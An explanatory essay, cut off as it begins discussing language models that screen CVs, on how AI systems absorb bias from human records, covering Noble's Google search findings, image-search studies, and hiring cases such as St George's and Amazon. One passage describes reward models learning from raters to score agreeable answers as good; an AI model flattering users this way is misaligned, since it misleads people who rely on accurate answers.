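# How AI systems learn harmful behaviour from people: the evidence from bias and discrimination

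## What it means for an AI system to learn harmful behaviour from people

Many AI systems learn their behaviour from records of what people have done, written or preferred. Some of those records contain prejudice, abuse or unfair decisions, which the systems learn and reproduce, according to a large literature. Two works often cited for this claim are Safiya Noble's book on search engines, *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), and an article on hiring algorithms by Gideon Mann and Cathy O'Neil (2016). Both concern biased outputs, meaning results that treat or portray some groups of people worse than others. But biased outputs can have several causes, and only some involve a system learning from the people who use it.

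### Weights, labels and context

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit data, rather than on rules that somebody wrote out. In the networks behind current systems, each weight is the strength of one connection. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), when the model produces a wrong output, an algorithm strengthens or weakens connections so that later outputs are closer to correct.

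In a simplified example, a firm trains a model on records of past job applicants. Each record has a label that the model must predict: 1 for "hired" or 0 for "not hired". The model starts with a score of 0.5 for every applicant and adds a single weight, *w*, for applicants from one particular college. At first *w* is zero. The first applicant from that college has the label 0, so the score was too high by 0.5, and the training procedure lowers *w* by a tenth of that error, to −0.05. The next rejected applicant from the college gets a score of 0.45, and the procedure lowers *w* to −0.095. It raises *w* when an applicant from the college was hired. After many records, *w* stays close to the value at which the increases and decreases cancel out. If the firm hired half of its other applicants but only a fifth of those from the college, that value is −0.3, which gives applicants from the college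 a score of 0.2.

Nobody wrote a rule against the college, and the weight *w* only summarises the firm's past decisions. The labels record those decisions but not the reasons for them, so *w* would settle at −0.3 whether the recruiters looked down on the college or the college taught the wrong subject. If the college admits mostly women, it is also a proxy for sex, meaning a permitted piece of information that partly reveals a protected one. Deleting the column marked "sex" would not change *w*.

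Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, have billions of weights. Developers first do most of the training on a huge collection of text from across the internet, using the next piece of each text as the label. Later they refine the model, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

After training, a language model works with the text it receives at the time, such as the user's question, the earlier conversation or a pasted document. This text is called the context, and it can completely redirect an answer without changing any of the model's weights. Stored data, such as a database the system can consult or notes it keeps about a user, falls between weights and context. Bengio and colleagues mention both further training and access to databases of recent facts as ways of keeping a model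 up to date after release. Further training changes the weights, but adding to a database does not, and an engineer can undo the addition by deleting the entry.

### The argument and its gaps

Stated as an argument, the general claim runs as follows.

1. Some human behaviour is harmful.
2. That behaviour ends up in a record, as data or as feedback.
3. Developers adjust a system to fit the record.
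4. So the system reproduces the harm.

Few people would dispute the first premise, although people disagree about which behaviour it covers. The second is only partly true, because developers filter what people have left behind before training a model on it. According to Bengio and colleagues, one purpose of this filtering is to reduce harmful content. The third premise leaves out that developers can use a later stage of training to penalise behaviour the model learned in an earlier one. The last step describes a tendency rather than a logical consequence, because a model generalises from its examples and may exaggerate a pattern in them or fail to learn it at all.

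Learning from people is one way an AI system can come to produce harmful output, so finding such output does not show that the system learned it from people. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which proposes studying AI systems somewhat as biologists study animals, treats the cause of each behaviour as an open question. The training data may be responsible, or the algorithm, or both. The paper lists several ways a machine can come by a behaviour. Engineers may design it in or choose examples that produce it, or the machine may acquire it from its own experience after release, as when a shopping site's recommendations shift with customers' choices.

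### Two senses of "interaction"

People often say that AI systems learn misbehaviour "through interaction with humans", but "interaction" is ambiguous. In the narrow sense, it means that people use a running system and the system changes as a result. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) presents a method that aims eventually at this kind of learning, with a model that keeps improving from its conversations with users without anyone labelling the data separately. The paper also warns that a malicious user could teach a carelessly built version to give harmful answers by verbally encouraging them. This warning describes a foreseen risk and is not evidence that it has happened.

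In the broad sense, interaction covers any recorded human behaviour, including that of people who had no contact with the system. For example, *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) describes hiring tools that learn from a firm's past hired and rejected candidates, and concludes that they currently amplify past biases. The recruiters who made the original hiring decisions had no dealings with the software.

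Noble's book and Mann and O'Neil's article are mostly about learning in the broad sense. They don't document systems picking up harmful behaviour in conversation with users, so citing them as evidence of learning in the narrow sense would overstate what they show.

Rahwan and colleagues instead distinguish "active human input" from "passive observations" of what people do. The two distinctions are independent. Someone who clicks on a search result is interacting live with the search engine but doesn't intend to teach it. A paid rater who compares two answers does intend to teach the system, but is not an ordinary user. So when a system is said to have learned something from its users, it may be something that none of them meant to teach it.

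### Bias, discrimination and where they come from

In statistics, bias is any consistent error. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too heavy are biased, even though no group of people is involved. In writing about discrimination, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes a related distinction between algorithms that help allocate benefits and burdens, such as loans or parole, and those that provide information, such as search engines and translation services. Discrimination is a stronger charge than bias, because it means treating people worse because of the group they belong to. In some legal systems it also includes disparate impact, where a rule or tool looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

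Deciding whether a difference is unfair can be hard. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

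An invented example shows how both can be true. Take two groups of 100 people. In the first, 50 will reoffend; in the second, 20. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. Its flags are right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. But among those who will not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 10 out of 50 in the first group (20 per cent) and 4 out of 80 in the second (5 per cent). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when the underlying rates differ, only a perfectly accurate tool can equalise both the meaning of a score and the rates of error. People can therefore agree on every output of a system and still disagree about whether it is unfair, even before they consider why the groups differ.

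In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined where bias in computer systems comes from. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes their work in its account of how algorithmic bias emerged as an academic field. They count a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so random errors and harmless regular ones don't qualify. They divide bias into three kinds.

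- Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that were there before the system.
- Technical bias comes from the system's design and its limitations.
- Emergent bias appears in use, after the design is finished, often because the users or their circumstances have changed.

A website that matches tenants with landlords could have pre-existing, technical and emergent bias. If it learns from landlords' past refusals, it reproduces their prejudices, which is pre-existing bias. If it lists applicants alphabetically and landlords stop reading after the first screen, applicants with surnames late in the alphabet are less likely to be seen. Where surnames differ between ethnic groups, the results will differ too. This is technical bias, and it can happen without anyone being prejudiced. If the site was built for English speakers and many newcomers to the city speak other languages,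 their disadvantage is emergent bias.

Pre-existing bias comes closest to the general argument, but even it doesn't require learning, since a programmer can write a prejudice in as a rule. Technical bias isn't learned from people. Emergent bias would include a chatbot that its users have corrupted, but also a system that stayed the same while the people around it changed.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, still use this division, but they regard bias as a property of the whole arrangement of models, users and organisations. Staff accept some recommendations and ignore others, their decisions become new training data, and after a few rounds the bias no longer has a single source. This is a fair objection to looking for one origin, and it is probably right for systems with such feedback loops. Tracing bias is still useful, because the remedies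 they list, including better data governance, interface design and user training, each act on a particular part of the arrangement, and choosing between them requires some idea of which part is causing the harm.

### Four questions

Four questions do most of the tracing.

1. **Who supplied the behaviour?** It might be recruiters, users, paid raters, strangers on the internet, or nobody. Sometimes the immediate supplier is another machine, because developers also train models on the outputs of other models, and the people are then a step further back.
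2. **By what route did it reach the system?** Past decisions, clicks, conversation, ratings and shared data are different routes, and each has its own weak points.
3. **Did the system keep it after the exchange ended?** If so, it matters whether it sits in the weights or in stored data.
4. **Does it go away when the human input is changed?** This is the causal test. If a developer retrains the model without the suspect records and the behaviour persists, those records were not the whole explanation.

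The fourth question is easy to answer wrongly. Developers often add a filter that blocks harmful outputs. This hides the behaviour but changes neither the human input nor the weights, so the behaviour's disappearance is not evidence of where it came from. A negative result can also mislead, because the same prejudice may run through thousands of documents, and removing a few hundred may change nothing even though they contributed.

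### Three assistants, one insult

Imagine three AI assistants that help people look for work. Each has just told a user that people from Northtown, an invented place, are lazy.

The developer of assistant A trained it on forty years of case notes from an employment office, whose clerks often wrote such remarks. Assistant B's developer trained it on ordinary text, without those notes, and then paid raters to choose between pairs of its answers. Occasionally an answer contained a jibe about a town, and the raters picked it because they found it funny, so training made jibes more common. Assistant C, whose training included neither the notes nor those ratings, was summarising a letter from a former employer that its user had pasted in, and the remark about Northtown was one of the letter's main points.

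A learned the insult from clerks, most of them long retired, whose case notes became training data. The insult is now encoded in A's weights, so it can appear for any user at any time. Destroying the case notes now would not remove it, but retraining A without them should.

With B, the raters supplied only a preference, so none of them need ever have said a word against Northtown. The insult is in the weights here too, but a developer would not find its source by searching the training text for slurs against the town, and would do better to change the raters or their instructions. Raters can instil a fault that they do not have themselves. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) describes a milder case from real systems. Developers ask raters which answer is more helpful, polite or empathetic, and give them no particular incentive to judge accuracy. The reward model,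 a second model that learns from those choices to score answers, then tends to score agreeable answers as if they were good ones.

C repeated an insult from the former employer's letter, which was in its context. The insult will not appear in a new conversation without the letter, so C has not learned anything in the ordinary sense. Whether it misbehaved at all depends on whether it presented the remark as the employer's opinion or as a fact.

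The answer to the third question can change over time, as C's case shows. If the assistant saves a note about the letter, it may repeat the insult next week even though its weights haven't changed, and deleting the note will stop it. If the company later trains a new model on its stored conversations, the employer's remark becomes training data like the clerks' notes, and C's successor may repeat it to strangers.

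An outsider could quickly tell C from the other two by opening a new conversation, because only A and B would repeat the insult there. Telling A from B is much harder, because chatting with a system won't reveal whether it learned the insult from clerks or from raters. Somebody has to look at the training data or, better, change it and train again, and companies seldom let outsiders do either. Rahwan and colleagues point out that the code and training data of the most widely used algorithms are mostly proprietary, and that in many settings the public can observe only the inputs and outputs.

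## Search engines: what Noble found and what caused it

Safiya Noble, who teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked in marketing and advertising for twelve years before she became an academic. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), she examined what Google returned for searches using words that describe women and Black people, and asked why the results were so often degrading. She blames Google much more than its users.

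### The searches

The book's main example is the phrase "black girls". Noble (2018), in *A Society, Searching*, the first chapter of the book, describes typing those words into Google in the spring of 2011, while looking for something to interest her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. The results page was full of pornography, although she had not typed "porn" or "sex". A friend had prompted her to try the same search in 2009, with a similar outcome. (Another part of the book puts the search for her stepdaughter in autumn 2010.)

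Noble kept a copy of the first page of results from 18 September 2011 and examined its wording. According to Time's extract from her book, one vulgar word for the female genitals appeared four times, "sugary" twice, and "teen", "hard-core" and "porn star" once each. She also opened the top unpaid result and the top advert, and compared their language with older stereotypes of Black women in American popular culture.

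This method of studying a few texts in detail for their meaning is called close reading. Noble also applied it to other searches. Google's suggestions for completing "why are black women so" included "angry" and "sassy". An image search for "professor style", which she made in 2015 while logged in to her own account, did not show professors who looked like her.

Noble coined two terms for what she found. "Algorithmic oppression" is the harm that automated systems do to women and people of colour, which she considers fundamental to how the web works and not just a series of glitches. "Technological redlining" is the use of digital decisions that profile people by race. The name comes from redlining in housing and banking, which produces racial inequalities such as higher interest rates for Black and Latino borrowers. Both terms describe an effect without specifying its cause.

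Noble reports that by August 2012 pornography no longer came first in the results for "black girls", though searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned sexualised material.

### How human behaviour gets into a search engine

A search engine uses automatic programs to copy pages from across the web, and stores an index of the words on them. When somebody searches, it finds the pages that match and puts them in order. That order depends on human behaviour in several ways.

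Google originally based its ranking on the links between pages. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, developed the method, called PageRank, as graduate students. They treated a link from one page to another as a kind of vote, much as scholars treat citations. A vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and each page divides its vote equally among the pages it links to.

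Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. Then B receives half of A's score, C receives the other half plus all of B's, and A receives all of C's. If the scores add up to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. These are also the shares of time that an imaginary surfer would spend on each page by following links at random. A and B have one incoming link each, yet A scores twice as high, because A gets the whole of C's vote and B gets only half of A's. (In the full method the surfer sometimes jumps to a random page, which gives every page at least a small score.)

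This calculation doesn't account for why somebody made a link, or whether a page is fair to the people it describes. Noble contrasts it with academic citation, where reviewers at least check a work before others can cite it.

Google also records what people do with the results. The most detailed public account is in a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) on how to restore competition after an American monopoly case. It describes a system called Navboost, essentially a giant table of what people searched for and which results they clicked. Google builds it from 13 months of searches by users worldwide, as much data as its competitor Bing receives in over 17 years. Google also tracks how long people hover over a link and how quickly they come back from a page. A group of newer ranking models, called RankEmbed, learns from a portion of 70 days of search records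 and from scores that human raters give to results. The ruling is about recent systems, so it doesn't show how much clicks mattered in 2011.

An invented example shows how clicks could produce the page that Noble saw. A thousand people search for the same two words. Three hundred want pornography and click on the same site. The other seven hundred want hairstyles, books, music or a local youth club, and their clicks are spread evenly over fourteen pages, 50 each. The pornographic site gets six times as many clicks as any other page, even though 70 per cent of searchers want something else. A search engine that ranked pages purely by clicks would put that site first, and the top position would then bring it more clicks.

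Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a search as someone types, drawing on what other people have typed. In France, an antiracism organisation sued Google because autocomplete attached the word "Jew" to people's names, and Google settled in 2012. Popular searches are poor evidence of popular opinions, however. Someone who types "women should not vote" may believe it or may be writing an essay on the history of the suffrage movement, and a system that counts phrases counts both searches.

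People who run websites study how search engines rank pages, then rewrite their own pages and arrange links to rise in the results. This is called search engine optimisation. In *What Search Engines Say About Women*, an article for the feminist magazine *Bitch*, Noble (2012) describes searching for "women's magazines" and reaching the eleventh page of results without finding *Bitch*. The results did include *Cosmopolitan*, whose owner could link its many publications to one another. Pranksters have used links in a similar way to create a "Google bomb", in which many people link a chosen phrase to an unrelated page. In 2005, the phrase "miserable failure" led searchers to George W. Bush.

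### Noble's explanation

Noble's main explanation is that Google is an advertising business and biases search towards its own profits and its advertisers' interests. She quotes Google's founders, Brin and Page, who predicted in an appendix to their paper on the search engine that engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over consumers.

Money could affect the results directly, because companies bought sexual adverts that appeared beside the unpaid results for "black girls". It could also affect the unpaid results indirectly, because a pornography company can afford search optimisation that a small charity can't. Noble also says that Google's advertising algorithm influences even the results that don't look like adverts, but she doesn't measure this influence.

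The dates are also evidence against the simplest version of her account. According to the extract in Time, Google did not block explicit adverts until 2014, about two years after it demoted pornography in the unpaid results for "black girls". Whatever it earned from those adverts was evidently not enough to keep pornography at the top.

Noble also attributes the problem partly to the people who design the system. She points out that Google employed few Black women and that engineering degrees rarely teach the history of racial stereotypes. When she taught that history to engineering students, they were stunned that nobody had mentioned it in their other courses. This plausibly explains why the problem went uncorrected for years, since Google had few of the staff most likely to notice it. It doesn't explain as well how pornography reached the top of the results in the first place.

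Noble rejects the explanation that a search engine simply mirrors its users and that they are the problem, because it leaves out the company that decides how the ranking works. In October 2013 the United Nations launched a campaign that placed real Google suggestions over the mouths of women in photographs, to show how far the world still was from gender equality. The suggestions for "women should not" included "vote" and "work". Noble thought the campaign was an important criticism of sexist attitudes, but she objected that it implied this explanation.

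Noble argues against the mirror view by pointing out that nobody had to type "porn" to get pornography. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who wanted pornography in the invented example didn't type "porn" either, and the engine inferred what they wanted from their clicks. But her point does show that the company makes a decision that users don't. When a phrase means different things to different people, the company has to decide whether the largest group of clickers gets the top of the page, or whether an ambiguous search should lead to pornography at all.

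Users still have a part in Noble's account, since the chapter describes search as a process that informs them and is partly informed by them. In an interview with Howard (2018), *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal*, she called advertising the "primary driver" of search engines, but added that men looking for pornography shape what everyone finds about women and girls. Even so, anyone who cites the book to show that AI systems pick up misbehaviour from their users is using it to support something close to the view its first chapter disputes.

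### What a close reading can establish

Noble says that she used "only a handful of illustrative searches", which cannot show how common degrading results were across Google as a whole. She acknowledges that results also vary with location, search history and filter settings, and she wondered whether teaching in the Midwest had affected what her classes saw. Repeating the search partly addresses this. Her students ran it in class in different years and found different pornographic sites at the top. Noble also kept checking at least once a month.

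The change in the results caused some confusion when the book came out. In its description of the book, Noble's publisher says that a search for "black girls" is likely to bring up sexually explicit terms, although Noble reports in the book that the results had improved years earlier. In February 2018 a historian at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, used its Twitter account to criticise the book because the search no longer produced the results the publisher described. The historian later admitted not having read the book, and apologised.

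A good reply to the complaint about numbers is that close reading has a different purpose. *Google Search*, an earlier article by Noble, asks what Google returns for "black girls" and what those results mean in their historical and social context. A single page of results can do much to answer both questions. The page is no less insulting because millions of other searches were harmless, and a girl who looks herself up sees that page rather than the average. Counting words on a large scale might also miss what troubled Noble, which was that the results had turned "girls", an ordinary word that children use for themselves, into a category of pornography.

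This reply justifies conclusions about what search results mean, but not about what caused them. Reading a results page closely cannot reveal the links, clicks, payments and code that produced it, and Noble had no access to any of these. She acknowledges that outsiders cannot know when or why Google changes its ranking.

Even the date of the improvement is uncertain. A note dated 15 April 2012, added to a copy of Noble's magazine article, reports that Google had recently changed the results. The book gives August 2012, and the extract in Time puts the change about five months after the article. Noble doesn't claim that the article caused the change. The book mentions Panda, an update to Google's ranking system, but Google first released it in February 2011, seven months before Noble saved the pornographic page, so at least the original version had not solved the problem.

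The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology companies, found the same association in another Google product, Keyword Planner, which suggests search phrases to advertisers. The tool gave 435 suggestions for "Black girls". Google's filter marked 203 of them as adult, and many of the remaining 232 would also have led to pornography. Searches for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same ethnicities, also gave mostly pornographic suggestions. The tool gave no suggestions for "White girls" or "White boys".

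LaToya Shambo, who runs a digital marketing firm, told The Markup that Google was holding up a mirror to the internet. Shambo thought pornography companies had probably created more material that Google could associate with "Black girls" than people writing for young Black women had. That may well explain the 203 adult suggestions, but it doesn't explain well why the White terms produced none, because the web has plenty of pages that mention white girls, including pornographic ones. Most likely, Google had blocked suggestions for the White terms and not for the others, although the company didn't say so. If so, the pornography came from the web, but the racial difference came at least partly from Google's uneven blocking, which the system had not learned from users.

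### Larger studies of image search

Image search has led to similar disputes. In 2016 Kabir Ali, an American teenager, posted a video in which a Google search for "three black teenagers" returned mug shots and "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, quotes Google's reply that image results reflect how often different types of image appear on the web and how people describe them. Researchers can only test a claim like this by comparing the results with something outside the search engine. Several teams have done so, mostly for gender, which is easier to compare with official statistics.

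In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with American employment figures. As Zuiderveen Borgesius reports, they found that the results slightly exaggerated gender stereotypes and slightly under-represented women. Women made up 11 per cent of the people in the results for "CEO", but 27 per cent of American chief executives. The results also portrayed the minority sex in an occupation less professionally. Seeing altered results shifted people's estimates of the real proportions by about 7 per cent on average.

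Google's image results for chief executives did not match the workforce, but its ranking may not have caused the gap, because the photographs available online may have been just as lopsided. To find out, researchers would need to compare the results with all the images that Google could have shown.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 52 nations and counted the men and women in the results. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in their results. This is good evidence that a search engine's output follows the society around it, since bias coming only from engineers in California would not explain the differences between countries. But the correlation doesn't show how inequality affects the results. In a more unequal country, newspapers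 may print more pictures of men, website owners may choose them more often, or searchers may click on them more, and any of these would produce the same pattern.

They then tested the effect on viewers. American participants saw image results for occupations that most people don't know, such as chandler (a candle maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Some saw about nine men for every woman, as in the results from the more unequal countries, and others saw about equal numbers. Before seeing any images, participants tended to imagine a man in these jobs. Those who saw the male-dominated results still did so afterwards, but those who saw balanced results did not, and they were also more likely to choose a woman when asked to hire someone. The effect is probably weaker for jobs that people know well, because they have more than the images to go on. In this experiment people learned from the search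 engine, which is the reverse of systems learning from people.

The largest comparison, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), examined the gender associations of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", in more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, and in billions of words from the same platforms. Gender bias was consistently more common in the images than in the text. Women were also more under-represented in the images than in the text, public opinion or US census data. In an experiment, people who used Google to find images of occupations had more biased beliefs afterwards than people who looked for written descriptions.

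The bias also appears in the pictures on Wikipedia and IMDb, which Google's users don't choose, so clicks on search results cannot be its only source. Much of it probably comes from the pictures that people take and publish.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Nine language models made the same association. This gap does not reflect the workforce, where women and men do not differ systematically in age, according to the US census. When ChatGPT wrote CVs, it made women younger and less experienced, and when it assessed CVs, it gave higher ratings to older men. Language models learn mainly from text, so finding the distortion in them too suggests that it is widespread in what people publish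 and not peculiar to image search.

### Tracing the "black girls" results

The four questions have only partial answers for Noble's main example. The behaviour could have come from the owners of pornographic sites, who wrote pages and arranged links, and from other people who linked to those sites and searchers who clicked on them. Google's engineers decided how much the pages, links and clicks each counted. Nobody outside the company has measured how much each group contributed.

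Noble noticed in early 2012 that Black Girls Rock!, a charity for young women of colour, had risen to the first page of results. The charity was running a national campaign for a television special, and she attributes the rise partly to the number of people visiting its site. This suggests that ordinary users could shift the ranking when enough of them wanted the same thing. But a television campaign also brings news coverage and new links, so the example does not isolate the effect of visits.

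The links a search engine learns from last as long as the pages that carry them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia describes click records that are partly stored as data and partly used to train ranking models, so some of the behaviour is stored in tables and some in the models' weights. If a table covers only the latest 13 months, older clicks drop out of it without anyone correcting them.

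The fourth question, whether the behaviour goes away when the human input changes, is the hardest to answer. The results improved in 2012, but nobody outside Google knows whether the links and clicks had changed or only the way the engine used them. Google's later use of BERT, a language model that helps judge whether a searcher is really looking for explicit material, is more informative. In 2022 Google reported that BERT had cut unexpected shocking results by 30 per cent in a year and had worked especially well for searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. Reuters' *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'* (2022) reports that the actress Natalie Morales found only pornography when she searched for "Latina teen" in 2019.

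The figure comes from Google, and the web and its users also changed during that year. But if it is right, Google removed nearly a third of these results by changing its search engine, without anyone persuading the public to search differently. This supports Noble's view that the company had a choice. Users may still be a source of the problem, because Google may only have stopped applying some people's taste for pornography to everyone else by guessing better what each searcher wants.

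Google now places summaries called AI Overviews, written by versions of its Gemini language models, above many of its search results. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google does not use clicks and searches in the main training of Gemini because it decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. It does use some "Search data" to train a model that helps produce the Overviews, but the government's lawyers never established what kind of data it uses or how much.

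Clicks can also affect an AI-written answer without being used in training. A language model that consults search results receives the retrieved pages as context, and search engines have selected such pages partly by what earlier users clicked. A degrading sentence about Black girls in an answer from Gemini might therefore come from the web text in its original training, from its later training for search, or from a page that ranked highly because earlier searchers clicked on it. Asking again with different pages in the context would help to identify whether a retrieved page was the source, but an outsider could not tell the two kinds of training apart.

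## Hiring software: learning from past decisions

Hiring software can learn from people more directly than a search engine does, because an employer can train a model on its own recruiters' choices. In *Hiring Algorithms Are Not Neutral* (2016), Mann and O'Neil argue that algorithms that screen job applicants can reinforce existing discrimination in hiring.

### Mann and O'Neil's argument

In *Algorithmic Equity in the Hiring of Underrepresented IT Job Candidates*, Yarger, Payton and Neupane cite the article as reporting that software was rejecting nearly 72 per cent of CVs before a human saw them, and that there was no established way to know whether it was systematically screening out Black and Latino applicants. Neither point measures discrimination, so the article is better evidence of a risk than of harm that had already happened.

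Kissler explains in *'Weapons of math destruction'*, a review of O'Neil's book of the same name, that O'Neil uses the phrase for mathematical models that are opaque, unfair and able to operate on a massive scale. O'Neil, a mathematician who worked on Wall Street before she became an activist, finds such models in college admissions, prisons and insurance as well as in employment. Scale matters in hiring because a software company can sell the same model to hundreds of firms, while a prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to only one. Even when such software is wrong, its verdicts "seem beyond dispute", according to the summary of an article O'Neil wrote for the *Guardian*, quoted in Statewatch's notice of it, *How algorithms rule our working lives*.

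Hannah Hilligoss, writing as a Harvard Law School student, quotes O'Neil's argument that data processes "codify the past". How much of the past a model codifies depends on what its developers train it to predict.

### How a model learns recruiters' habits

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that this kind of software involves two algorithms. The "trainer" searches old records for the scoring rule that best predicts an outcome chosen by a person. The "screener" is the resulting rule, which scores new applicants. If the chosen outcome is whether an applicant was hired, the best rule is the one that most closely imitates the recruiters, including any prejudice they had.

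Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a firm, and 300 of each are qualified. The recruiters hire 240 men and 150 women, all of them qualified. A qualified man then has an 80 per cent chance of being hired, and a qualified woman 50 per cent. A model trained to predict these decisions from sex alone will give each man a score of 24 per cent and each woman 15 per cent. These scores exactly match the rates at which the recruiters hire male and female applicants.

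The firm then deletes the column marked "sex". But the CVs still mention, say, a netball club that 60 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men belong to. Membership is connected with who got hired only through sex, and the model now uses it to sort applicants.

| | Women | Men | Hired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netball on the CV | 600 | 50 | 102 | 15.7% |
| No netball on the CV | 400 | 950 | 288 | 21.3% |

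Most women get the lower score and nearly all men get the higher one, so the average is 21.1 per cent for men and 17.9 per cent for women. Deleting sex from the data has reduced the gap from 9 points to about 3, and a single line on a CV accounts for what remains. The 50 men who play netball now get the lower score too, and the 400 women who don't play get the higher one.

Netball is a proxy for sex in this example. Real CVs contain many proxies, and a model that combines them can reproduce more of the gap. In *Hiring by Algorithm*, Ajunwa, Friedler and colleagues (2016) showed that algorithms could predict protected information with high accuracy from data that looked neutral.

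Changing the label works better than deleting the column. If the firm trains the model to predict "qualified", men and women both score 30 per cent, whether or not their CVs mention netball. The original model suffered from label bias, meaning that the recorded answers differed between groups in a way that the applicants' qualifications did not.

Few firms have records of which applicants were qualified, since employers usually see how people perform only if they hire them. Firms therefore use substitute measures, which can bring biases of their own. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report on hiring tools published by the research group Upturn, gives the example of performance reviews that favour men. A model trained on those reviews may predict that men will perform better, even if recruiters hired fairly. One company that screens CVs found that its model treated being called Jared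 and having played lacrosse at school as strong signs of success.

Another employer wanted staff who would stay for a long time. Distance from work was the best predictor, but it was also strongly correlated with race. The label may have been accurate, and the managers may not have been prejudiced. The model could have learned a true fact about commuting and still excluded people in a segregated city because they lived too far from work.

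Hiding a protected characteristic from a model can make it less fair. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. A model would need access to race to learn that those students later get better grades than their letters suggest and adjust its predictions.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented case of software copying human selectors comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which used a computer program in the 1980s to decide which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a correlation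 of 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

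Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, in December 1986. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, the commission published its findings in February 1988. The school accepted that the findings were proven and changed its admissions procedures.

The AI Incident Database, an online catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the case under the title "Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem". A person, not a training procedure, fitted the program to the panel's decisions, so it did not learn in the modern sense. But the evidence about the cause of its bias is unusually good, because the program's author set out to copy the panel and measured how closely the copy matched. Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program reflected existing bias and introduced no new bias.

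That is probably right, though the figures don't quite prove it. With a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent, the program's penalties could still have been somewhat larger or smaller than the panel's. Somebody also had to write the step that inferred race from surnames. Once the program was making all the initial choices, the habits of the 1970s selectors could continue whether or not later staff shared them. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained.

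St George's still had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it made them wonder what was happening at the other schools.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

The most famous case is much less clear. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations to rate candidates from one to five stars. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

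By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring software was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The models also gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not rule out that they would use other proxies for gender.

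Dastin attributes the problem only to the predominance of men among the old CVs, not to prejudices the models had learned from Amazon's recruiters. An imbalance like this does not by itself lower women's scores. If 900 men and 100 women apply, and the recruiters hire 90 men and 10 women, a model that predicts who was hired will give everyone a 10 per cent chance. Women's scores would fall if the recruiters had hired a smaller share of women than of men. They would also fall if the models rated new CVs by how closely they resembled old ones, even if the recruiters had been fair. Dastin does not report what outcome the models predicted, so his account fits both explanations.

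The models also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said that Amazon shut the project down when the technology was returning results almost at random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can find proxies for sex in the wording of CVs, but poor evidence about how many women lost jobs as a result or whose prejudice was to blame.

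### Language models that read CVs

Employers can now give CVs to general-purpose language models instead of training a model on their own records. Researchers test these models with a method economists developed to study human employers. They submit applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the responses.

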